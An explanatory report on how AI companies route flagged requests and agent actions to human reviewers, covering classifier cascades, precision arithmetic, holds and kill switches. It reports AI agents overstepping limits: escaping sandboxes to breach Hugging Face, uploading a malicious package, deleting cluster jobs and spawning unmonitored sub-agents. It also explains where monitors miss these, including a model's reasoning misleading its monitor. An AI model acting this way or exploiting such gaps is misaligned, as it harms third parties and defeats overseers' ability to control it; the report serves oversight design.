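# Human review of requests flagged by AI: escalation, blocking and the reviewer bottleneck

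## What human review of flagged requests is

Human review of flagged requests is a safety control for AI systems. Software scans what users send to a model, what the model writes back, or what an AI agent (a model that can run commands, edit files or make payments) is about to do. It flags items that may be harmful, and a person then looks at a flagged item and decides what happens to it. Banks and hospitals used similar reviews long before chatbots existed.

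The argument for adding human reviewers is that software can scan everything but handles ambiguity badly. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, considers human reviewers potentially harder to exploit than automated monitors, at least in the near term, and better equipped to handle cases where a policy is unclear. It also calls manual review "inherently slow and difficult to scale" and notes that users lose privacy when a stranger reads their conversations.

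### One question, from flag to record

A vaccine researcher might ask ChatGPT why the respiratory virus they are growing in a laboratory keeps giving poor results, and what to change. Someone who wants to cause harm might ask the same question in exactly the same words. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, lists troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment among the kinds of "dual-use" help (useful for both good and harmful ends) that the company restricts for ordinary users.

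Fast classifiers first flag any conversation that touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Some of them work on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. A slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, then classifies the response using a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category. In higher-risk uses, the system also stops sending text to the user while a check runs. This pause is called a hold, a block that lasts until a person or an automated system decides whether to lift it. If the check finds nothing harmful, the system resumes sending text, which is called a release. The user may see a notice during the hold, but OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that the notice alone does not mean the company has found a violation.

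So far, software has imposed and lifted the hold without human involvement. People enter later, and they mostly judge the account. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes a sequence that runs from a blocked response to automated review, with human review "when needed". Under the Astra card, accounts that reach certain risk thresholds may similarly go to deeper automated review and "in certain cases, manual review". A single question about a failing virus culture probably never reaches a human reviewer, but a series of them might.

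If it does, the reviewer's job is to supply context. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post mainly about violence, describes trained reviewers who read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. For the virus question that could mean checking whether the same person had earlier asked about a thesis chapter or about infecting a crowd. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation, or escalate, meaning pass the case to someone with more expertise or authority. Depending on the case, OpenAI may then add monitoring, tighten the blocking on the account, point the user to its access programme for vetted biologists, or suspend or ban them. Users can appeal. (The post on violence reads as if trained staff look at every flagged account, the Astra card as if they see only some. The card is later and deals with biology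 directly, so it is the better guide here.)

The last part is a record of what the software flagged, what the reviewer saw, what they decided and why. Without it, an appeal has little evidence to draw on, and nobody can work out afterwards how often reviewers get it wrong. OpenAI asks users who contest repeated blocks for the exact safety message, the model, the date and time with time zone, and the request ID. These details show some of what the record must contain.

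### Who reviews, and what they can stop

The virus question was a user's request to a chatbot. Much the same control applies when an agent requests permission to take an action and when a laboratory monitors its own models, but the reviewer and the reviewer's powers differ in each setting.

The person who reviews a flagged chatbot request normally works for the company that runs the model. OpenAI describes its reviewers as "trained personnel" in its post, without specifying whether they are employees or contractors. According to the Frontier Model Forum, authorised Microsoft employees assess content flagged in the Azure OpenAI Service when the classifier's confidence is too low or the context is complex. These reviewers can cut off an account. OpenAI may also ban the same person's other accounts, and it notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

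Review also involves the customer when requests arrive through an API, the interface other companies use to build their own products. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends that developers attach a "safety identifier", a code for one end user, to each request. OpenAI can then block that person without blocking the rest of the organisation. It lists risky or suspicious biology or chemistry as current grounds for doing so. Developers can send OpenAI's warnings to their own investigators, who may know the end user far better than OpenAI does.

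With agents, the reviewer is often the user who set the task or someone at the firm that deployed the agent. The reviewer usually gets an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow the agent's next action. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* describes how this works. When the agent tries to use a sensitive tool, the program records an interruption and saves its state instead of running the tool. The application then approves or rejects the pending action, and the run continues from the saved state, even if hours have passed. The reviewer can stop a single action, such as cancelling an order or running a shell command, without ending anyone's access.

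The approver need not be a human. The guide's wording is "a person or policy", and its sample program, which cancels a customer's order, approves every pending action in a loop without asking anyone. The program is only a demonstration and shouldn't be given much weight, but a developer who copies it will have an approval step without human review. The guide's instructions for cybersecurity work are stricter. Developers are to pause ambiguous or high-risk actions for explicit human approval, record decisions and outcomes, and fail closed, so that an action stays blocked if no review arrives in time.

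GPT-6 Astra adds a second way for users to review an agent's conduct. A monitor checks the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, for example by deleting files without being asked, and can pause the conversation. In some products, the user then reads an explanation, reviews what the agent did and chooses whether to resume. Conversations stopped in the API cannot be resumed. Users are well placed to judge whether a model has misbehaved because they know what they asked for. They should not make the decision when the concern is their own conduct, which is why the virus question goes to OpenAI's staff.

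People who know what they asked for can't always judge the result. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents check new clients. When the software flags a possible compliance violation, someone has to work out whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which takes more than skill at sorting alerts.

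Laboratories also monitor the models they use internally. IT Brief Australia reported on an OpenAI monitor, built with GPT-5.4 Thinking, that reviewed internal coding agents' interactions within 30 minutes of their end, assigned each a category and severity, and alerted staff. LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment*, a secondary account, reports that the reviewers came from the company's Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response teams and that the monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over the monitoring period. OpenAI's claim that the monitor caught every interaction employees had reported themselves is encouraging, but it doesn't cover problems that both the monitor and the employees missed. The newer internal system for Astra pages people who can stop a workload (a running job), which is a much larger intervention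 than stopping one user's account.

### Before the act and after it

Review before an act, such as an approval prompt, can prevent harm, while review afterwards, such as a check 30 minutes after an agent has finished, can only limit it. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that, in March 2026, exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Catching it ended the exposure but could not undo the exposure that had already happened.

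The line is harder to draw for written answers, because the answer and the harm are separate events. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation from July 2026. Hundreds of users had reportedly asked how to make poisons or biological weapons since the previous summer, and some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report them to the authorities, which the law did not require. The suspensions came after the answers, but possibly before any harm.

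How much late review helps depends on a hypothesis in OpenAI's threat model. The company is less worried about any single bad response because it expects that an attacker "would likely need repeated, tailored troubleshooting across multiple steps". On that view, a ban after the third answer still comes in time, and late review is useful for the virus question because the person asking is stuck and will return. The argument weakens as answers become more complete, because someone who already has a usable guide has less reason to return. It does not apply to agents. If an agent deletes a database, the deletion itself does the harm, and reviewers have no later step at which to intervene.

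A pause can look like advance review even when the action has already happened. Astra's external misalignment monitor runs alongside the agent without clearing each step first, and OpenAI concedes that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. The user who is asked whether to resume may therefore be seeing harm that has already occurred. A faster monitor would narrow this gap, and IT Brief Australia noted that reducing the earlier internal monitor's delay could eventually allow checks before actions.

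### Four words for error

Whoever reviews, and whenever, the quality of the flags sets the terms of the work. Results from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, can illustrate the vocabulary. It tested whether Astra with its safeguards refused requests that SecureBio had designated for refusal, and whether it allowed benign ones. It refused 82.9% of the first group and allowed 95.3% of the second. The test counted the model's own evasive answers as refusals along with outright blocks, so these are not pure flagging rates, but they will serve. Applied to an imaginary 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, they give this:

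| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 829 | 47 |
| Not flagged | 171 | 953 |

The 47 harmless requests in the top row are false positives. Recall is the share of harmful items that the software flags, here 829 out of 1,000, or 82.9%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 829 out of 876, or about 95%. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful. In this table it is 50%, which is far higher than is realistic, and precision drops steeply when harmful requests are rare.

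Raising recall tends to lower precision. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused only 66.2% of the requests it should have refused but allowed 99% of the benign ones. On the same imaginary 2,000 requests, Astra catches 167 more harmful ones and blocks 37 more harmless ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed request does, how much a block disrupts a researcher's work, and how often each happens in practice.

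Filling in the table also requires knowing which column each request belongs in. SecureBio knew because it had sorted the requests itself. Nobody knows for the virus question, and the company often uses the reviewer's verdict as the correct label when it later scores its software. If reviewers consistently err in one direction, the measured precision will be wrong in that direction too.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

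Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out in detail what human oversight of "high-risk" systems should involve. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says these systems include critical uses in education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. A general chatbot answering a virology question does not obviously count as high-risk, so for much of the review described above, Article 14 is a point of comparison rather than a binding rule.

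It also does not bind anyone yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They start on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which concerns products that EU safety law already regulates, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

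As currently worded, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop a system, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight measures must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar.

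These powers let people intervene, but the general rule does not require a person to approve each output before it takes effect, so a firm could comply with reviewers who mostly check outputs afterwards. The exception is remote biometric identification, where the deployer (the organisation using the system) may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

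Article 14 also requires providers to supply the system in a way that lets overseers remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. This is a modest requirement, since a reviewer can know about automation bias and still approve whatever the software recommends. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points to an asymmetry in how the Act divides responsibility for the problem between providers and deployers. That matters in practice because the deployer, not the provider, usually sets the reviewer's workload and working conditions.

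There is no settled way for a regulator to test any of this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes options ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist would confirm that the stop button exists and that the manual mentions automation bias, but it would take an experiment to find out whether reviewers catch the system's mistakes.

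## How requests are selected for a person to read

A company that receives millions of requests a day can have people read very few of them, so it selects in stages, which engineers call a cascade. A detector that uses little compute runs on every request, a model that uses more compute examines whatever the detector flags, and people read what remains. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on misuse detectors for Google's Gemini models, traces the idea to work by Viola and Jones in 2001.

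In that paper's version, the low-compute detector is a probe, a small classifier that turns a model's internal activations into a score. The probe passes items that score below a lower threshold and flags items that score above an upper one. A prompted language model classifies the items in between. Widening the gap between the thresholds sends more items to the language model, which uses more compute.

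The main risk in a cascade is that the fast first detector will dismiss something important, because no later stage will see it. *HydroJEV* (2026) describes one way to reduce this risk in a screen for cyber-attacks and faults in water networks. The fast screen can close a case only by finding it harmless, and it passes every alarming case to a slower judge. It can still dismiss a real attack, which *HydroJEV* treats as the worst error. A stricter version therefore closes a case only if a second method agrees that it is harmless, and sends the case for review if the fast screen returns no answer.

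### Ten million requests a day

Suppose a company receives 10 million requests a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, so 100 are harmful. Its detector has a recall of 99% and flags 0.1% of harmless requests. These numbers are invented, and the recall is optimistic. Dataconomy's *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, running under a biological-risk monitor, declined 98.7% of risky prompts in a simulated test. But that test did not account for people who rephrase a blocked request, and GPT-6 Astra did much worse in SecureBio's later test.

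The imaginary detector catches 99 of the 100 harmful requests. It also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, so its precision is about 1% (99 of the 10,099 flagged requests are harmful). If a person needs 5 minutes to read each flagged request, a day's flags take about 842 hours, enough work for 140 people reading 6 hours each.

*Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) gives a formula for the share of items that a detector passes on:

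p = πR + (1 − π)F

Here π is the base rate, R is recall and F is the share of harmless items that the detector flags. In the paper's test, 8% of the cloth images showed a defect. The screener caught all of these but also flagged 49% of the images without a defect, so it forwarded 53% of all images, and 85% of those were false alarms. False positives determined how many images it forwarded, although the authors had expected the rarity of defects to keep that number low.

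The effect is far stronger with requests. The harmful term, πR, is about 0.00001, while the harmless term is about 0.001, a hundred times larger. If the number of harmful requests halved, the company would still need about 140 readers, whereas halving F would cut that to about 70.

A more expensive model can then check the detector's flags. If it keeps 95% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones, it passes on 94 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones a day. Reading these 294 requests takes 24.5 hours, slightly more than four people's daily reading time. Precision rises to 32%, so about one in three requests they read is harmful. Total recall falls from 99% to 94%, because the second model wrongly dismisses about five harmful requests a day that the detector had caught.

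### When two stages are really one

The second stage helps this much only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system), works this out with likelihood ratios. A detector's likelihood ratio is its recall divided by the share of harmless items it flags. This is 0.99 / 0.001, or 990, for the cheap detector and 0.95 / 0.02, or 47.5, for the costlier model.

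Before any flagging, the odds that a request is harmful are 1 to 99,999. Multiplying by 990 raises them to about 1 to 101, the 1% precision above. Multiplying again by 47.5 raises them to about 0.47 to 1, the 32% precision. The second multiplication is valid only if the two stages err independently, meaning that a mistake by the detector does not make a mistake by the model more likely.

Developers often break that condition by using the same family of models for both stages and changing only the prompt. Such stages tend to fail on the same inputs, and *Agentic Security* calls two prompts to the same model "one detector with extra latency". In the extreme case, the judge repeats all of the detector's mistakes, so its likelihood ratio falls to 1 and precision stays at 1%.

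A milder form of the problem arises because the 10,000 harmless requests that the detector flags are not a random selection of harmless requests. They include virology theses and security homework, which look harmful to software. A model that wrongly keeps 2% of ordinary traffic might wrongly keep 20% of these flagged requests. People would then have 2,094 items to read, and the company would need 29 readers instead of four. So a company should measure its second stage on items that the first stage has flagged. OpenAI's system for Astra, which uses classifiers on the model's activations and then a reasoning model, at least combines two different kinds of detector, though nobody can tell from the design alone how often both fail on the same request.

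### Moving the thresholds

Suppose loosening the low-compute detector raises its recall to 99.9% but makes it flag 1% of harmless requests, while tightening it lowers its recall to 90% and the share of harmless requests it flags to 0.01%. The higher-compute model works as before.

| Cheap detector | Flagged per day | Left for people | Reading hours | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
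| Loose | 100,099 | 2,095 | 175 | 5.1 |
| As above | 10,099 | 294 | 24.5 | 6.0 |
| Tight | 1,090 | 106 | 9 | 14.5 |

Loosening the detector stops less than one additional harmful request a day, but it adds 150 hours of reading and gives the costlier model ten times as many items to process. Tightening it reduces reading by about 16 hours but lets through eight or nine more harmful requests.

The company could instead leave the detector alone and loosen the more expensive model, so that it keeps 99% of true flags and 10% of false ones. People would then read 1,098 items in 91.5 hours, and the system would miss two harmful requests rather than six. Each additional harmful request caught would take about 17 more hours of reading, compared with about 175 if the company loosened the detector. These results depend on the rates, but a company that knows its own rates can do the same calculation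 before hiring reviewers.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested its cyber classifiers on records of three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The classifiers flagged more than 40% of Claude's turns in each record, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session. But Anthropic doesn't run the classifiers in such exercises, because they flag too much of the legitimate work.

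A first stage can also flag too little, which is less obvious from the outside. *VX-One* (2026) tested a network-security cascade on a day when attacks made up 0.5% of the traffic. The first stage flagged just 0.11% of traffic, and 5.9% of its flags were right, six times the precision in the worked example. But these figures imply that it caught only about 1.3% of the attack traffic, which a manager who looked only at the length of the queue might not notice.

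### Counting what the software missed

Harmful items that nobody flagged are much harder for a company to count than flagged items, and how much harder depends on which stage of the cascade missed them.

In the worked example, the more expensive model discards 9,805 items a day, about five of them harmful. Someone reading those items at random would expect to find a harmful one after roughly 165 hours, so the company can measure how many harmful items the model discards if it is willing to pay for the reading. The requests that the cheap detector never flagged include one harmful request among nearly 10 million, and finding it at random would take more than 830,000 hours.

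Companies therefore use indirect checks to estimate the share of bad requests that the system misses. They plant known bad items in the traffic and count how many are flagged, or they compare the flags with a separate source such as staff complaints. Small checks prove little. If ten planted items are all flagged, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). With a hundred items and no misses, the upper limit is 3%. Planted items must also resemble real bad requests, which is difficult when the company has seen few of them.

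### OpenAI's internal coding agents

IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents had run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions. No real session reached the highest severity level, which is for rare and serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming.

The 1,000 or so moderate-severity alerts amount to about 46 a week, from at most one session in 20,000. Many came from staff deliberately testing the system, so the number of real problems was smaller. The total is therefore little help in estimating precision, and it is even less help in estimating recall. The absence of top-level alerts could mean that no agent schemed, or that the monitor cannot recognise scheming.

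OpenAI's best evidence on recall is the match with employees' own reports, but its strength depends on the number of reports. If there were only ten, the miss rate could still be as high as 26%. The monitor and the employees are probably not independent either, because employees report behaviour that looks strange to a reader, which is also the easiest kind for a language model to flag.

### Anthropic's fifty sessions a week

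Anthropic published a more detailed account of its selection process in its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview. One monitor examines what the company's internal agents write, including their reasoning, and another also examines the prompts they receive. Each flags about 1% of the traffic it covers. A second stage then filters out common false positives, which removes 95% of the flags from the monitor that covers prompts. Software summarises the remaining sessions and passes the most worrying to researchers, who read about 50 a week. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's account of the company's next report, gives the same figure.

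Anthropic's figure of about 50 a week is close to OpenAI's 46, which may be a coincidence. Anthropic's software ranks sessions and researchers read those at the top of the list, so the figure seems to reflect how many sessions they have set aside time to read. If so, they would read about 50 a week however the agents behaved, and a steady count would not be evidence of steady behaviour.

Anthropic tested for misses on a very small scale by planting five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic. Four came through the second stage, which is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 34%. The company did not run a similar test on the second stage for its other monitor. It also regularly changes the filters without measuring recall again, so the result may not apply to the current version. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this.

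The second stage also missed serious accidents. Twice, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged the exchanges, but the second stage, which was built to find sabotage, did not pass them to a researcher, probably because it favours the kinds of behaviour that Anthropic considers most dangerous.

A monitor also misses whatever it doesn't sample. According to ai.rud.is's account of the August report, the monitor with access to prompts covered 25% of the consequential actions agents took through common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. Agents act many times in a session, so a 25% rate catches at least one action in most long sessions. If the sampling is random, a session with ten such actions has a 94% chance of having at least one examined. At the 0.2% rate, even a session with a hundred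 actions has only an 18% chance.

Anthropic did not log some AI use, so there was no record of it to sample. In one case described in the same blog, an employee whose use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive cluster. The agent started sub-agents, which were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of the activity from the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic posted on 31 August, reports that the company has since extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

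### A search of 481 million transcripts

The largest of the three funnels was a search for past incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic looked for cybersecurity exercises in which Claude had reached the real internet, although its instructions described a closed simulation. Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts because there were so many and time was short, and it found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from exercises that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, and found a fourth incident, from January.

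Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from exercises, training runs and other internal sources. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. People could not feasibly have read them all, since at 5 minutes each that would have taken about 767,000 hours. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

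The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. Even with a fair sample of four, the true miss rate could be as high as 53%, and this sample was not quite fair because the people who designed the search already knew what the incidents looked like. The result also doesn't cover less severe incidents. Still, the search used two quite different methods, a scan for addresses and a model that reads the transcripts, so both stages are less likely to have failed on the same ones.

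Anthropic's routine monitoring would have done worse. The company ran it on the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, roughly the rate at which the April version flagged ordinary traffic. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, the flag rate rose to about 50%. The assumption of independence can therefore fail in a way that the arithmetic of cascades omits, because a model's reasoning can lead the detector to make the same mistake as the model.

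In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticizes the company for starting to review its transcripts only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. By then the earliest incident Anthropic had reported was about three months old. The office argues that nothing in the company's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This is a little overstated, because Anthropic's later tests indicate that its routine monitor would have flagged two of the first three. But the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

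### What people may read

All three funnels cover the companies' own agents, exercises and training runs, which staff can read with few objections. Reading customers' conversations would raise more objections. The funnels' numbers also don't apply to those conversations, because the public asks for different things and the base rate of harm is probably different.

Staged selection protects customers' privacy as well as reviewers' time. In the worked example, a company using only the first-stage detector would have its staff open about 10,000 harmless requests a day, or 3.65 million a year. Adding the second-stage model, which uses more compute, cuts this to 200 a day, or 73,000 a year, but two-thirds of the requests people read would still be harmless. Reviewers may also see much more than the flagged request. OpenAI's reviewers, for example, read the surrounding conversation and look at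 the user's earlier behaviour. A reviewer could open weeks of a biologist's unrelated conversations because of one sentence about a failing virus culture.

At the loose threshold in the table, staff would open about 2,000 harmless requests a day, ten times as many as before, to catch roughly one more harmful request. This gives a company a reason to keep its thresholds high even when it can afford more reviewers.

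Deletion sets a firmer limit, because nobody can review what the company no longer holds. Some business customers have zero-retention terms, so the provider does not keep their data. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who prefer that it keep none. It argues that a cyber campaign or an attempt to develop a biological weapon can consist of requests that each look harmless, so someone has to see them together. Anthropic reports that several attackers were using stolen accounts or keys against the customers themselves, and that it caught them only by looking across many requests.

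The argument is good for the virus question, where the reviewer contributes only context and a thesis chapter from last week could settle the matter. But the burden falls on every customer, including those who have nothing to hide from a reviewer but are legally required to keep their records from outsiders. The blogger expects heavily regulated customers to leave.

Stored conversations also let a company search again after its software has failed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic ran contractors' chats without those filters for eleven months, during which the system recorded no flags. Anthropic then needed to search the chats again, which would have been impossible with zero retention.

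## Blocking a request until a person decides

When software flags a request for review, the company can hold it until a reviewer decides, or let it run and step in later if the reviewer finds a problem. If the company holds the request, the vaccine researcher with the failing culture has to wait for an answer. If it lets the request run, the researcher gets an answer immediately, but so does anyone who asks the same question in order to hurt people.

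A hold also needs a rule for when nobody decides, perhaps because the reviewer is asleep or the checking software has crashed. A system that fails closed keeps the item blocked until a decision arrives, while one that fails open lets it through. Failing closed is usually the cautious choice for a virology answer, because the researcher can wait until morning. It is less clearly cautious when the blocked item is urgent. If an agent needs approval to disconnect a leaking database at 3 a.m. and nobody responds, keeping the action blocked prolongs the leak.

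Someone or something must also be able to lift the hold, whether other software, the user, or a reviewer with no stake in the task. OpenAI has published at least three designs that combine these choices differently.

### Three OpenAI designs

In the mildest kind of hold, software both imposes the hold and lifts it, much like the automated check on the virus question. OpenAI may delay the whole response to an API request until the check ends, and if the request fails, the user sees none of the response.

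OpenAI tells users that the same checks can extend from a single request to a whole account. If the software flags many of an account's requests as risky, the checks may run for a time on everything the account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, two of OpenAI's models. A vaccine researcher who had spent the week on virology could then wait longer for help with a grant application. The extra checks end once recent activity looks ordinary again, and further risky requests prolong them. Clicking the thumbs-down button sends feedback but does not end the checks.

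A different design, for long agent sessions, lets the user decide. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. Staff saw it take unwanted actions that OpenAI's tests had not anticipated, and the company suspended access. It then built a monitor that follows the whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can together produce a result the user would never have approved. Like Astra's monitor, it can pause the session and let the user decide whether to resume.

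OpenAI tested this by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated all the misses low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on the machine it was using, but the command timed out. The rating may be fair because the damage would probably have stayed on that machine, but avoiding that damage was luck. The test was also rough because the replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour.

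In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later set out a monitoring system in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It covers training runs and evaluations in which capable models use tools. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends its highest-priority alert and pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the procedures call for the teams to "immediately pause" the run, which is a little stronger than OpenAI's wording.

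| | Delayed API response | Paused agent session | 30-minute rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the check | The response waits | The session waits | The activity continues |
| Who decides | Software | The user | The paged teams |
| Without a decision to release | The user sees nothing | The session stays paused | The teams should pause it after 30 minutes |

In the bottom-right cell, the policy favours stopping, since the teams don't have to prove that anything is wrong. But the mechanism fails open, because the activity runs until somebody stops it. If the teams miss the page or argue for an hour, the activity continues.

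### What happened to the half hour

Letting an activity run for 30 minutes is reasonable if serious harm takes much longer than that to develop, and OpenAI has some evidence that it can. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company replayed the Hugging Face incident with its expanded monitoring in place. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. In the original incident, the agents breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours after leaving the sandbox, so even if the team had used its full half hour, it would have had over a day to spare. However, OpenAI built the system after the incident and knew what it needed to catch.

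In September 2026, an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the environment's network controls. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. People were then confused about whether to stop it, and someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours later, roughly five times the half hour that the August rule allows.

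Detection was fast and a person was already looking, but the step from looking to stopping the activity failed. A design that needs a human decision to stop an activity is most vulnerable at that step.

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job gets an ID, which it sends to the inference engine (the software that runs the model) with each request for output. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a person or a monitor has ordered the job to stop, the engine starts rejecting its requests within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the engines briefly store recent permissions instead of checking every request. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the experiment's own code may keep running, but it gets no more output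 from the model.

Control Room fails closed, meaning that if it goes down for any reason, including sabotage, the engines reject every request until it returns. Diario TI reports that this already applied to all research jobs with frontier models when OpenAI announced the system, and that the company expected to cover the remaining research jobs within days.

However, that only protects against a broken service, and a person can still take too long to decide. The 35 seconds begin when the order to stop arrives, and in September the order took hours. Control Room would have shortened that incident only if the monitor had sent the order itself, which it can do in severe cases. In other cases, a timer could stop any job whose alert nobody had cleared after 30 minutes. It would also stop good runs whenever the teams were busy, so OpenAI would need to know how often its alerts are false.

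### When a hold is worth the delay

Whether to hold a flagged request depends mainly on the precision of the flags. Call it p. Let H be the harm that the company averts by holding a harmful request instead of letting it run during review, and let C be the cost of delaying a legitimate one. The average benefit per flagged request is pH and the average cost is (1 − p)C, so a hold pays when

pH > (1 − p)C

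or, rearranged,

H/C > (1 − p)/p

The right-hand side is the number of harmless requests that the company holds for each harmful one. In the earlier example of 10 million requests a day, the cheap detector alone had a precision of about 1%, so the harm averted by holding a harmful request would have to be at least 99 times the cost of a delay. After the second model checked the flags, precision was 32% and the required ratio was about 2. If a delay costs the researcher $5, holding a harmful request must avert at least $495 of harm with the detector alone, or about $11 with the second model's check.

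The formula omits the reviewer's time, because someone reads the request either way. It also omits the computing needed to run the monitor, because the monitor runs whether or not it flags a request. OpenAI puts that computing, under its August system, at roughly 20% of what the monitored model activity uses.

H is easy to overestimate because it covers only the extra harm that the hold prevents, and most people who ask a chatbot about poisons will never poison anyone. H is small when a later ban would prevent nearly as much harm, which may be true of biology questions. It is large when the act itself does the harm, as when an agent deletes a database. At the same precision, it can therefore be right to hold the agent's action but let the chatbot's answer through.

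The argument for holding biology answers anyway is that the worst case is so bad. Suppose one harmful request in a million leads to an outbreak that costs $10 billion, and a hold would have prevented it. H then averages $10,000. That is 2,000 times the $5 cost of a delay, more than enough to justify holding everything the cheap detector flags. If the true chance is one in a hundred million, the ratio falls to 20, and a hold is worth the delay at 32% precision but not at 1%. Nobody knows the chance to within a factor of a hundred, so improving precision is more attractive than arguing about H.

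Large stakes do not justify holding every request. In the same example, one in nearly 10 million unflagged requests was harmful, so even a ratio of 2,000 is thousands of times too small to justify holding them.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and a wrongful refusal costs more than a delay. Let r be the share of harmful requests that the reviewer keeps blocked, w the share of legitimate ones that the reviewer wrongly refuses, and L the cost of such a refusal. A hold then pays when

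prH > (1 − p)(C + wL)

If 32% of flagged requests are harmful, the reviewer keeps 80% of those blocked and wrongly refuses 5% of the legitimate ones, and each wrongful refusal costs $200, then the harm averted must be at least $40, up from $11. Most of the increase comes from the wrongful refusals, even though the reviewer makes few of them.

### Making the hold cheaper or narrower

The formula may also explain why OpenAI treats requests, users and whole organisations differently. Holding one response delays one person, but cutting off a company with 10,000 customers because one of them is dangerous would affect 9,999 others. To justify that, the harm averted would need to be about 10,000 times the harm to each of them. Under its guidance for GPT-5, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning when an organisation repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds. It stops access only if the requests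 continue past a deadline, usually seven days. Developers can attach a safety identifier to each end user, which makes a narrower, and so faster, block possible.

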